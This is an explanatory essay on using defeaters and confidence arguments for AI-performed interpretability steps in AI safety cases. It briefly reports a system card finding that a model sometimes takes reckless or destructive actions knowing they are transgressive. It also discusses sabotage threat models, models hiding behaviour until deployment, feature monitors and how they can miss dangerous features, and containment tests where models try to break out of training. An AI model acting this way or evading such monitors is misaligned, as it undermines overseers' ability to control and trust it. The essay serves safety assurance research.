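# Defeaters and confidence for inference steps that an AI performs in a safety case

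## Safety cases, AI interpreters and defeaters

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear systems, medical devices and operating systems, and AI developers have begun to sketch them for language models. Some of these sketches rely on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Because these networks are so large, researchers increasingly use another AI to do part of the interpretation. The safety argument then includes a machine-performed step, in which an AI rather than a person infers what the model's recorded activity means.

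Safety engineers handle steps that might be wrong by writing down each specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference could fail. They call each reason a defeater and try to show that it is false. Where they can't, they have less confidence in the case. They developed this method on keypads and test procedures, so applying it to one AI's interpretation of another extends the method, and much of the difficulty comes from adapting it.

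### How a safety case fits together

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, compares a safety case to a legal one. A trial has evidence, such as fingerprints and witnesses, and an argument, in which the attorneys explain why the jury should take the evidence to show guilt. Test results in a safety case likewise need an argument that explains why they should be taken to show safety.

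Their smallest example has a top claim, "The system is safe", supported by two subclaims, that hazard A is gone and that hazard B is gone. Two items of evidence support the subclaim about hazard A, and one supports the subclaim about hazard B. A reader goes down the tree and puts "because" at every branch, but the diagram leaves out the rule that justifies each inference. The rule for the top inference is something like "a system with none of its hazards left is safe", but there may be a hazard C that nobody thought of.

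*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) separates the steps at the bottom of the tree, where evidence supports a claim, from the steps higher up, where claims support other claims. A claim is a statement about the world that is true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment. Someone therefore has to judge whether a given test log establishes a given claim, and this judgement can be wrong even when the log is accurate.

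Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published three hypothetical safety-case sketches for models that might be capable of sabotage. It uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, under which a case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must concern a given application in a given environment. A case for a coding assistant inside one company therefore doesn't carry over to a public release of the same model.

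### How an AI interpreter works

An AI interpreter is an AI system that examines another model's internals and reports what they represent or do. In practice it is a sequence of tools, each of which can fail in its own way.

The chain usually starts with a learned dictionary. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers at every word or word fragment. Single entries in that list, the neurons, are poor units to read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore train a small second network, commonly a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

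$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at one point, $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are fixed directions that the training finds, and $a_i(h) \ge 0$ is how strongly direction $i$ is present. The dictionary usually has many more directions than $h$ has numbers, but the training pushes almost all the $a_i$ to zero on any given text. Each direction in this learned dictionary is a feature, which researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

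The words "treat as" make that definition looser than the one Barez and colleagues use, in which a feature's activity must both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. Training a dictionary establishes neither, because it rewards an accurate and sparse reconstruction of $h$. A direction can therefore be easy for people to interpret and still have no effect on what the model computes next. The survey lists this among the field's classic pitfalls.

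The features in the dictionary have no names, so a language model labels them. It receives a sample of passages on which one feature is strongly active and proposes a short description, called the feature label, such as "Python code that reads and writes files". In the standard pipeline, another model then uses only the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the feature's recorded activity.

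Labels describe what is present in the model at some moment, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. To trace that computation, researchers build a replacement model, a simpler and more readable model that stands in for parts of the original. They typically replace the blocks that transform information at each position with layers of sparse features, then follow which features raise or lower which others, all the way to the output. The resulting graph describes the replacement model, and separate measurements of faithfulness are needed to establish whether its findings also hold for the original. Replacement models can also take a lot of compute to train. Barez and colleagues report that training one common kind for a model of nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours.

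An auditing agent is a language model that can call the other tools, look at the results, choose the next experiment and write a report. In the survey's example, the agent audits a model that hides a gender bias, with no person in the loop. It first trains a probe, a small classifier, to find out whether the model's activity carries information about gender. It then turns the probe into a direction, adds it to that activity and checks whether the model's answers change.

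Agents like this are hard to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out that their findings are open-ended, can differ substantially from run to run, and often have no known right answer to compare with. One way to get a known answer is to use a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw, and see whether a method finds that flaw. The benchmark *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some agents on that benchmark only prompt the model and never look at its internals, so they are auditors but not AI interpreters. A planted flaw may also look different inside a model from one that arose by accident, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own sketch.

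The main reason to use an AI interpreter is the volume of work. Barez and colleagues refer to millions of features in a frontier model. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, to get through one million. Fine-tuning the model afterwards would put some of the results in doubt.

Anthropic's interpretability sketch shows the obvious compromise, in which people examine only a shortlist of features by hand. A weaker model labels every feature in the dictionary, and the developers shortlist those whose labels concern deception, secret agendas or malign plans. They also add features that become active when the model is instructed or pushed to misbehave. The sketch is hypothetical, and its author thinks that none of the three sketches fully succeeds, but it is a clear published example of a machine performing a step in a safety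 case. If the machine gives a dangerous feature a harmless label and the experiments also miss it, no person looks at it.

A hundred human readers would each make somewhat different mistakes, but Barez and colleagues warn that a single labelling model can repeat one systematic error across every feature it handles. If the model fails to recognise one kind of deception, it could mislabel all the relevant features.

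### Three kinds of defeater

It is reasonable to infer "this feature stands for X" from "the strongest examples are all about X". Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and new information can overturn it. Goodenough and colleagues write the general form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and everything after "unless" is a defeater. The list is left open because nobody ever knows all the defeaters.

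*Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 conference paper by the same three researchers (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein), gives the standard example. Someone argues from the premise that Tweety is a bird to the conclusion that Tweety can fly, relying on the unstated rule that birds can fly. An objector can challenge the premise, the rule or the conclusion, and each has its own kind of defeater.

Suppose an AI interpreter reads the twenty passages on which a feature is most active. All twenty are polite apologies, so it labels the feature "polite apology". The developers see nothing worrying in the label and leave the feature off the shortlist for human review.

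| Kind of defeater | Target | Tweety | The label "polite apology" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin. | The feature is just as active when the model hides a failed task from the user and apologises for nothing. |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat. | Through an indexing error, the twenty passages belong to a neighbouring feature. |
| Undercutting | The inference | Tweety is a bird of a flying species, but still a juvenile. | The interpreter drew its passages only from customer-service transcripts, where apologies are everywhere. |

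A rebutting defeater, if true, shows that the claim is false, as when Tweety turns out to be a penguin and so can't fly, or when a feature's label is wrong. The other two kinds weaken or remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. If Tweety is a bat, the argument fails, but its conclusion is still true because bats fly. The indexing error is similar. The label might be right by luck, but the developers have no evidence for it until they pull the correct passages. In the customer-service example, the twenty passages do belong to the feature and are apologies, but the developers can't use them to tell whether the feature is for apologies or for something else that often appears near apologies. Drawing another twenty from the same transcripts wouldn't help.

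Undercutting defeaters are probably the easiest to overlook in an interpreter's output, because every fact in the report can be correct even when those facts don't support the conclusion. For example, a reviewer who opens the twenty passages will find an apology in each one.

Bloomfield and Rushby name only rebutting and undercutting defeat, and they count inadequate evidence as undercutting. The three-way division is more useful for machine-performed steps because it separates cases where the interpreter used the wrong data from cases where it concluded too much from the right data, and the two need different repairs.

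### Doubt about a claim and doubt about its argument

A claim can be true even if the argument for it gives it no support. Goodenough and colleagues use the example of an argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. We then learn that his parents were both foreigners without settled status there, and birth in Bermuda doesn't make such children citizens. Harry may still be British, because he may have lived in the United Kingdom and applied for citizenship, but his birthplace is no longer a reason to think so.

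They therefore distinguish justification for a claim, which the argument and evidence provide, from justification for *belief* in the claim, which comes from finding and eliminating defeaters. This distinction matters in practice when an AI performs the step. If the label "polite apology" is correct only by accident, the interpreter's procedure is flawed, and other labels in the dictionary may be wrong because the interpreter used the same procedure to produce them.

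Safety engineers can address the two kinds of doubt in separate arguments. Goodenough and colleagues recount that Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 to split the case into a safety argument and a confidence argument. The safety argument identifies the system's hazards and explains why they are under control. The confidence argument shows how far a reader can believe the safety argument's reasoning and evidence. It attaches to particular points in the safety argument, and at each point it has to show that the step has credible support and that the remaining weaknesses have been identified and are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues wanted the split partly for readability, since mixed arguments tend to ramble. In an AI case, "no feature linked to sabotage was active during the trial" would belong in the safety argument, and "the interpreter rarely gives such features a harmless label" in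 the confidence argument.

### Where the methods come from

The underlying idea is Francis Bacon's eliminative induction, in which confidence in a hypothesis grows as investigators rule out reasons for doubting it. A supporting observation adds no confidence unless it rules out such a reason. From 1970 onwards, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed this into a system of "Baconian probability". If investigators have identified four doubts and eliminated two, the hypothesis has a Baconian probability of 2 out of 4. This can't be reduced to 1 out of 2, because that would hide one of the two remaining doubts. A score of 0 out of 4 means that investigators haven't yet eliminated any doubts, not that the hypothesis is false.

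The types of defeater come from a separate line of work. Stephen Toulmin argued in 1958 that everyday arguments rest on rules that themselves need defending, and that their conclusions are open to rebuttal. John Pollock later distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining defeaters in 2010. The Software Engineering Institute's 2012 report combined defeaters with eliminative induction, using defeaters to identify doubts and eliminative induction to explain why removing those doubts should raise confidence. The 2013 paper added the confidence map, a diagram of claims and their defeaters. By 2015 the method was called eliminative argumentation, and *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defined confidence as "absence of doubt".

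BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system. The company had prepared assurance cases for the system in most years from 2010 to 2016. BlackBerry QNX reports that the technique seems to make a case more honest, but does little to help anyone trying to get an inadequate product approved.

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby launched in 2020, also uses defeaters, but its main argument is positive and runs from evidence up to the top claim, whereas eliminative argumentation builds the whole case out of refuted doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby want each reasoning step to be as close to deductive as possible. They say engineers should search for defeaters systematically and record them, as they do with hazards in a hazard log. Some doubt will always remain, and they ask that the people responsible know about it, examine it and consciously decide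 to accept it. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) addresses how much confidence a finished case provides. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats a defeater as a recorded doubt that a smaller case of its own can confirm or refute.

In this literature, AI has mainly been used to help people generate defeaters. Viger (2025) reports on practical experience with this in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. A silly defeater from a language model wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but an AI interpreter's mistake is more serious because the safety case depends on its conclusion being right.

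## Writing the machine's step into the argument

Reviewers can challenge an inference only if they can find it in the safety case. A step performed by a machine is easy to leave out, because a developer can describe the interpreter's work as preparation for the argument rather than as part of it. Anthropic's interpretability sketch omits the step in this way, although its author acknowledges most of the other things that could go wrong.

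### The labelling step in Anthropic's sketch

Anthropic wrote the sketch in 2024 from the point of view of an imaginary developer who can't rule out that its model is capable of sabotage. The developer must address three threats. The model might sabotage the organisation that uses it, for example by inserting subtle vulnerabilities into software. It might behave well in tests and hide other behaviour until deployment. It might also undermine oversight when developers use it as a checker, for example in automated interpretability.

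The developer makes two main claims in reply. The first is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering monitors on a chosen set of features. The second is that the model can't adapt its behaviour to testing or deployment without the developer noticing. To support the second claim, the developer strengthens features that seem tied to whether the model treats a statement as true. The developer can then make the model act as though nobody were monitoring it, and compare this with how it acts when it believes it is being tested.

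The set of features the monitors watch limits how well they work. After the weaker model labels the dictionary, people read the shortlisted features and sort them into moderate concern, such as deception, and high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If a high-concern feature becomes active, the session ends. If this happens more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer goes back to a weaker model.

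Anthropic describes the machine labelling under "Setup". The closest claim in the argument is a subclaim that the whole feature-learning pipeline is good enough to detect concerning reasoning with high probability. A reviewer who distrusts the labels therefore has no specific claim about them to challenge.

The validation also treats the pipeline as one unit. The imaginary developer tests it on three model organisms that represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. If features keep their meaning through the later stages of training, the developer can reuse those it found in the base model. Otherwise it reruns the whole pipeline on each organism, including the labelling, without using any information about how the organism was trained. In both versions, some features of concern are active whenever the organism misbehaves and inactive in benign situations. Switching them off stops the misbehaviour,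 which is evidence that they help cause it.

Even if these results were real, they would be fairly weak evidence. Suppose the three organisms were a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong, which is a generous assumption. A pipeline that missed 63% of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. A failure would also be hard to trace, because the test doesn't distinguish a bad label from a missing feature.

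The sketch therefore relies heavily on a game between two teams. The red team builds a model that misbehaves in a specific context and tries to get it past the blue team, which runs the full pipeline. The red team knows the procedure but not the particular features, and it must explain how such a model could plausibly arise in training. In the sketch, the blue team always wins. Anthropic concedes that it isn't clear what should count as winning. The blue team might lose a round, improve its methods and win every later round, but it may by then have adapted to the kind of misbehaving model that the red team knows how to build.

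Several of Anthropic's other caveats concern the features themselves. A feature for harmful intent may be active whenever the model writes about Voldemort. The dictionary may lack a feature that matters, or the model's representations may shift during long reasoning. Whether a feature is worrying may also depend on the circuit it is part of.

The developer trusts the labelling model partly because it is too weak to trigger any of the sabotage evaluations. The subtlest features might need a stronger labelling model, which might itself be able to undermine oversight. The developer would then need grounds for trusting that model, perhaps from another labelling model, and so on without end. Anthropic suggests that weaker models might still do part of the labelling, but doesn't work out how.

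### Five building blocks and their side-claims

Traditional assurance cases allow reasoning steps of any form, so a step like the labelling can be written as part of a description and not shown as a separate step. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows only five kinds of step, called blocks. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and don't come from a published case.

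| Block | What it does | In a case about sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a general claim precise | "The assistant is safe" becomes "the assistant will not sabotage this company's code during the trial". |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over components, hazards or periods of time | The claim divides over Anthropic's three sabotage threats. |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about a different model or property, usually closer to the evidence | A claim about recorded features replaces a claim about the model's reasoning. |
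| Calculation | Works out a value for the whole from values for the parts | The chance of sabotage in the trial follows from the chances for each type of task. |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to the record that supports it | A monitoring log supports the claim that the monitor raised no alarm. |

Each block usually carries a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the subclaims to entail the conclusion. If an argument divides over hazards, for instance, the side-claim is that the developers have found all the hazards and considered them in combination as well as one by one. With $W$ for the side-claim, $S$ for the subclaims taken together, $C$ for the conclusion and $\supset$ for "implies", Bloomfield and Rushby write the step as

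$$W \supset (S \supset C), \quad \text{which is equivalent to} \quad (W \land S) \supset C.$$

Logically, a side-claim is another subclaim, but it is kept separate because it is about whether this way of arguing from the subclaims works, while the subclaims themselves are about the system. The side-claim's author can support it with its own argument, move it to a separate subcase or leave it as an explicit assumption. In each case, a reviewer can attach a defeater to it.

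Bloomfield and Rushby are strict about entailment. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, they argue, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a two-page summary, allows a step that falls short, provided that its author flags it as inductive and takes special care over it. For a machine-performed step, the strict version is the better starting point because an author who has to make the step deductive must write down everything that the interpreter needs to have got right.

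### What the evidence shows and what the case needs

Evidence enters an Assurance 2.0 argument in two steps. First, an evidence incorporation block supports a measured claim, which states what the evidence literally shows, such as "the tests reached this level of code coverage". Then a substitution block leads from the measured claim to a useful claim, which states what the evidence has to mean for the safety case, such as "there is no unreachable code". The second step usually relies on an outside theory, which the author has to name.

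Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the Second World War to show why it matters to separate measured claims from useful ones. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, so it counted the bullet holes in planes that came back damaged. It found 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. The measured claim covers only damage to planes that returned, while the conclusion that the fuselage needs more armour is a useful claim about survival. Writing out the measured claim in full makes it easier to see that the engine figure was low because planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald advised the air force to put the armour where there were no holes.

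An interpreter's shortlist creates the same kind of problem. The developers have data only on the features that the interpreter picked out as relevant to sabotage, so the claim "No sabotage feature was active" depends on the interpreter's selection as well as on measurement. If the interpreter overlooked the important features, they are missing from the data, just as the lost planes were.

### An invented case with a million features

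The following example is invented, including its numbers and its division into four side-claims. A company wants to use a coding assistant internally. It has transcripts of the assistant at work and recordings of the assistant's internal activity. A learned dictionary divides that activity into 1,000,000 features. An AI interpreter labels them all and selects 400 that might concern sabotage. People read those 400 and mark the ones they find suspicious. The interpreter then searches the recordings for activations of the marked features and reports none.

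The measured claim is that *the record contains no suspicious activation among the 400 features that the interpreter selected and people read*. The useful claim is that *the model did not reason about sabotage in these transcripts*. A substitution block connects the two, and it needs four side-claims:

- **W1.** The labels are right: any feature that takes part in reasoning about sabotage has a label from which this is recognisable.
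- **W2.** The dictionary, or the replacement model if the interpreter used one, captures the relevant computation: if the model reasons about sabotage, at least one feature for it is active.
- **W3.** The interpreter's search and report are complete and honest: it selects every feature whose label points to sabotage, and it reports every activation of the marked features.
- **W4.** The human review is sound: people recognise a sabotage feature when they read one.

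To check that the four side-claims are enough, suppose that the model did reason about sabotage somewhere in the transcripts. Then a feature for that reasoning was active (W2). Its label showed that it represented such reasoning (W1), so the interpreter put it among the 400 (W3). The people who read it marked it as suspicious (W4), and the interpreter reported its activation (W3). But the record contains no such activation, so the model did not reason about sabotage. The proof fails if any of the side-claims is false.

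Each side-claim needs careful wording. Taken literally, "the labels are right" means that all of a million labels are correct, which is almost certainly false and more than the argument needs. If the interpreter labels a Python feature as a Ruby feature, the mistake has no bearing on sabotage. W1 as written above covers only mistakes that could hide a dangerous feature. It is still a demanding claim, and a later step of the example assigns numbers to W1 through W4 instead of treating them as true.

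Writing the step out like this also shows how little the human review can do. People read 400 of the 1,000,000 features, or 0.04%. They can catch a false alarm, where the interpreter has shortlisted something harmless, but not a dangerous feature among the other 999,600. At a minute per feature, the reading takes less than seven hours, so a company could easily have a second team repeat it. That would strengthen W4 but not the other three side-claims. If the only description of the step in a safety case is that "human experts reviewed all flagged features", the description is accurate, but it directs the reader's attention to what may be the least doubtful part of the step.

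The useful claim is also limited to the reasoning in these transcripts. The company needs further arguments, higher in the tree, that the transcripts resemble the work the assistant will do next month and that the assistant couldn't do serious damage without reasoning about it in a form that the dictionary captures. Even a perfect interpreter wouldn't supply either of these arguments.

### Where to put the doubts about the interpreter

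W1 to W4 are about how far to trust a finding, so they could also go into a separate confidence argument of the kind Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed in 2011. *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* (Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, 2015) describes how that proposal works in a diagram. A small black square, called an assurance claim point, is placed on a link in the safety argument and refers the reader to a claim in the confidence argument.

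There are three kinds of assurance claim point. A point on an inference needs reasons to think that the premises are sufficient for the conclusion. A point on context needs reasons to think that it is the right context, which in the invented case would include the choice of transcripts. A point on evidence needs reasons to think that the evidence is trustworthy and appropriate, which would include the honesty of the interpreter's record. The reader can therefore see from the location of the square what kind of doubt is at issue, and the main argument stays short.

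Jarzębowicz and Wardziński say the drawback is that the two arguments are harder to see together. They think a confidence argument makes sense only in the context of a particular step, since a testing method that works for one software module may be inadequate for another that runs several processes at once. They therefore give each step a rationale, an element that explains why its premises justify its claim in that context. The rationale is the root of a small local confidence argument, and a software tool can show the safety argument, the confidence argument or both.

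The researchers tried this on an assurance case for an infusion pump, a medical device that delivers drugs to a patient. The safety part of the case had more than 600 elements, including 96 claims. One person was to review it step by step, and a second was to check the results. The review produced 127 defeaters, counting only doubts that the reviewer found credible. The number may reflect that case more than assurance cases generally, because the case was an incomplete research draft that seldom explained its inference rules. The researchers resolved some defeaters by adding a confidence argument and others by changing the safety argument itself. Strictly separating the two arguments could make the second kind of repair less likely, since the people who maintain the confidence argument would be looking at a different document.

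The side-claims for a machine-performed step should probably stay in the main argument. If W1 is false, the useful claim doesn't follow, and a reader who sees only the safety argument needs to know that it depends on W1. The evidence *for* W1 is better kept in one separate subcase, linked from every step that relies on the interpreter. The same interpreter may have labelled the features behind a dozen findings, and repeating its test results at each one would produce the rambling text that Hawkins and colleagues wanted to avoid. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński allow for such links, and Assurance 2.0 has reusable subcases for standard methods. The links also show which findings are affected if the interpreter turns out to be unreliable.

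### What developers published in 2026

It is hard to find a clear example from 2026 of a developer crediting a finding about a model's internals to an AI interpreter and stating how confident it is in that finding. The nearest cases are in system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and tests. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them.

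That is a useful claim. The measured claim behind it might be that certain features with labels about breaking rules were active during those actions. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one depends on all the questions that W1 to W4 raise, and on whether an active feature amounts to awareness. Anthropic's sentence gives no level of confidence beyond the word "indicate", and it leaves open whether people or another model interpreted the activity.

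A month later, in the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic does state its confidence, but in words and for the assessment as a whole. It rates the overall alignment risk as "very low" and adds that the covert capabilities it observed don't reduce its confidence relative to earlier models. This verdict may well be right, but a reader can't tell from "very low" how much the verdict would change if one machine-performed step turned out to be wrong.

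Machines do much of the evaluation either way. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi relays commentator Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 itself or other Claude models did so much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, Anthropic also used the model to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it. An interpreter from the same family as the model it examines may share that model's blind spots, which makes both W1 and W3 harder to defend.

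OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and don't cover deployment. OpenAI also recommends using AI agents, alongside manual review, to clean up training datasets.

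By November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced, and describes teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out of its training environment. If they fail, OpenAI has some evidence that the containment works. The inference has a similar structure to one based on interpretability. The measured claim is that OpenAI's models found no way out, and the useful claim is that there is no way out that a model in training could find. The side-claim connecting them has to include that the attacking models really tried.

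### The safety engineers' objection

Some safety assurance specialists think AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers cite the record of safety cases in other industries to justify using them. They argue that this justification fails if the researchers don't also adopt the techniques behind that record.

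Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In aerospace or nuclear engineering, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the operator retires the system. AI developers mostly focus their safety cases on the decision to deploy, and argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

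This objection applies fully to the invented case. "No suspicious activation recorded" means that someone examined a finished model and found nothing. Even if all four side-claims hold, this result could support only one branch of a safety case, alongside others about how the company trained the assistant and what it will do after deployment. Anthropic's sketch answers the objection a little better because it includes a commitment about development. The imaginary developer never uses the learned features in training, since this could teach the model to avoid the features that its monitors watch. A reviewer could check that commitment against training records without trusting any interpreter.

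Feakins and colleagues also criticise the way some AI safety cases connect claims to evidence. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. The measured claim and the side-claims are meant to fill this gap.

Their own case study doesn't quite avoid it. One branch concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. A goal in that branch is that interrogating the model's internals "increased understanding of the model's situational awareness". The evidence is an interpretability result in which fewer than X% of examples indicated such awareness, with X as a placeholder. The diagram attaches this result directly to the goal, without showing who or what interpreted the internals, or why a low percentage should mean that the model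 was unaware rather than that the technique missed the signs. The goal is also about the developers' understanding, so it could be true even if the model were dangerous. A useful claim would be that the model's good behaviour wasn't merely a result of recognising a test, and supporting it would require side-claims much like W1 to W4.

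## Listing the defeaters

Writing out W1 to W4 gives reviewers something to attack, but they still have to come up with the attacks. Eliminative argumentation has an easy procedure for this, and the main difficulty is knowing when to stop.

### Three questions, asked again and again

Goodenough and colleagues take an argument apart and ask a different question about each type of element:

- For each claim, what would contradict it? The answers are rebutting defeaters.
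- For each piece of evidence, why might it be invalid? The answers are undermining defeaters.
- For each inference rule, when could the premises be true and the conclusion still be in doubt? The answers are undercutting defeaters. Someone has to write the rule down first.

Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless" and undermining ones with "But". Goodenough and colleagues recommend finding a claim's defeaters before working out how to eliminate them, because the defeaters determine what evidence the argument needs. A team that starts from the evidence it already has will probably list the doubts that this evidence resolves.

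The team then refines each doubt. Whatever it offers to eliminate a defeater is itself an argument with its own claims, evidence and rules, so the team asks the same three questions about it. The team repeats this until nobody can think of another credible doubt.

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and colleagues let a reviewer start with a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" and attach it to any part of the argument. Until someone investigates the doubt, that part counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

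### The keypad example

Goodenough and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a medical device whose user types in settings on a keypad. They draw the result as a confidence map, in which inference rules and defeaters have their own boxes beside the claims and evidence.

The top claim is that the design has dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Three things would contradict it: users press two keys at once by accident, different users read the markings differently, or one press registers twice. The inference rule is that if the team has dealt with all the design errors it identified, it has dealt with the entry errors. An undercutting defeater for this rule is that the team may not have identified all the design errors.

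The example then follows one branch, about the markings:

- **Claim:** The keypad markings are unambiguous.
  - *Unless* an analysis of the design reveals ambiguities. (Evidence against this: a design review found none.)
    - *But* the reviewed design is not the current one. Eliminated.
    - *Unless* the review process was deficient. Eliminated, because the review followed accepted practice.
  - *Unless* users made errors because they misread the markings. (Evidence against this: the logs show no user errors.)
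    - *But* the logs are inaccurate. Eliminated.
    - *Unless* there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. Eliminated.
    - *Unless* the users were atypical. **Open.**
    - *Unless* the conditions of use were atypical. **Open.**

The branch contains eight defeaters, but the six at the bottom replace the two above them, so Goodenough and colleagues count four out of six as eliminated. A conventional safety case would have stopped at the logs, but the map shows why that is too early. Tests with only experienced nurses in a well-lit room would reveal little about how a tired relative would use the device at night, even if the logs were accurate and free of errors.

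The branch about the review process ends with the claim that the review followed accepted practice. The map gives no evidence for this claim because its authors see no reason to doubt it. That is reasonable for keypads, since people have reviewed user interfaces for decades. No comparable practice exists for AI interpreters, so the claim "the interpreter followed the standard procedure" would need several more levels of doubt beneath it.

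### Twelve defeaters for the invented case

An example by Goodenough from 2015 is a closer model for the coding-assistant case. A software tool analyses a program's code and reports no errors. He lists four reasons to doubt the report: the tool can't detect some errors, engineers used it incorrectly, a person reviewing possible errors dismissed a real one, or the tool never analysed some of the code. Even a perfect report wouldn't rule out errors that such tools don't look for, such as timing errors or mistakes in the specification.

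An interpreter's report of "no suspicious activation" is open to much the same doubts. Goodenough also notes that pieces of evidence of the same type share defeaters, so a company could reuse much of its list for the next interpreter report.

We need evidence to question, so suppose the invented company offers one item for each side-claim. For W1, it offers high label scores. For W2, it offers a comparison showing that the replacement model, which the features belong to, usually predicts the same next word as the assistant. For W3, it offers a trial in which the interpreter found the planted flaw in several model organisms. For W4, a second team read the 400 features and marked the same ones as the first team. The defeaters below are also invented.

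| | Defeater | Kind | Attacks | What would eliminate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Unless a feature that takes part in reasoning about sabotage has a harmless label | Rebutting | W1 | In staged sabotage, every feature that helps cause it has a label that reveals this. |
| D2 | But the company scored the labels on the same passages the interpreter used to write them | Undermining | W1 | The scores are as high on new passages. |
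| D3 | Unless the labels fit only the passages where a feature is most active | Undercutting | W1 | The labels also predict weak and moderate activity, including in coding work. |
| D4 | Unless a high average score hides bad labels on the few features that matter | Undercutting | W1 | Features linked to sabotage score as high as the rest. |
| D5 | Unless the assistant can reason about sabotage without activating any feature for it | Rebutting | W2 | In many kinds of staged sabotage, at least one such feature is active every time. |
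| D6 | Unless the replacement model reaches the assistant's answers by a different computation | Undercutting | W2 | Switching off features in the assistant itself changes its behaviour as the replacement model predicts. |
| D7 | But the company compared the replacement model with an earlier version of the assistant | Undermining | W2 | A new comparison with the current version gives the same result. |
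| D8 | Unless the interpreter left a suspicious label off the shortlist | Rebutting | W3 | An interpreter from another developer searches all million labels and adds nothing. |
| D9 | Unless the interpreter failed to report an activation | Rebutting | W3 | A simple script searches the recordings for the marked features and finds none active. |
| D10 | But the interpreter knew about the planted flaws from documents and didn't find them in the internals | Undermining | W3 | It finds flaws that nobody has described in writing. |
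| D11 | Unless the model organisms are easier to diagnose than a model whose flaw arose by accident | Undercutting | W3 | It also finds flaws that nobody planted. |
| D12 | Unless the reviewers fail to recognise a sabotage feature | Rebutting | W4 | They mark every known sabotage feature that the company hides among the 400. |

Some of these defeaters are easy to deal with. Once people have marked the suspicious features, a short script can look for them in the recordings by comparing numbers. For D9, it is therefore better to give this search to a script than to argue that the interpreter does it reliably.

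D8 is hard to rule out by having people read a random sample of the labels that the interpreter didn't shortlist. Suppose they read 3,000, which takes 50 hours at a minute each, and find nothing suspicious. They can then be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the unshortlisted labels are suspicious. But that could still be about 1,000 of the 999,600 labels, and one could be enough to hide sabotage. A second search of all the labels is a better test, provided that the second interpreter doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

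The twelve defeaters also depend on one another. The tests for D1 and D5 use staged sabotage, and the known sabotage features in the test for D12 would probably come from staged sabotage too. If, as in D11, planted flaws look different inside a model from accidental ones, all three tests provide much weaker evidence, so counting D11 as only one doubt among twelve would understate its importance.

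### Where to look for more

The most specific defeaters come from known failures. Several entries in the table, including D3, D6 and D11, restate weaknesses that interpretability researchers have themselves described. This source is limited by the literature, which contains little on interpreters that work as agents.

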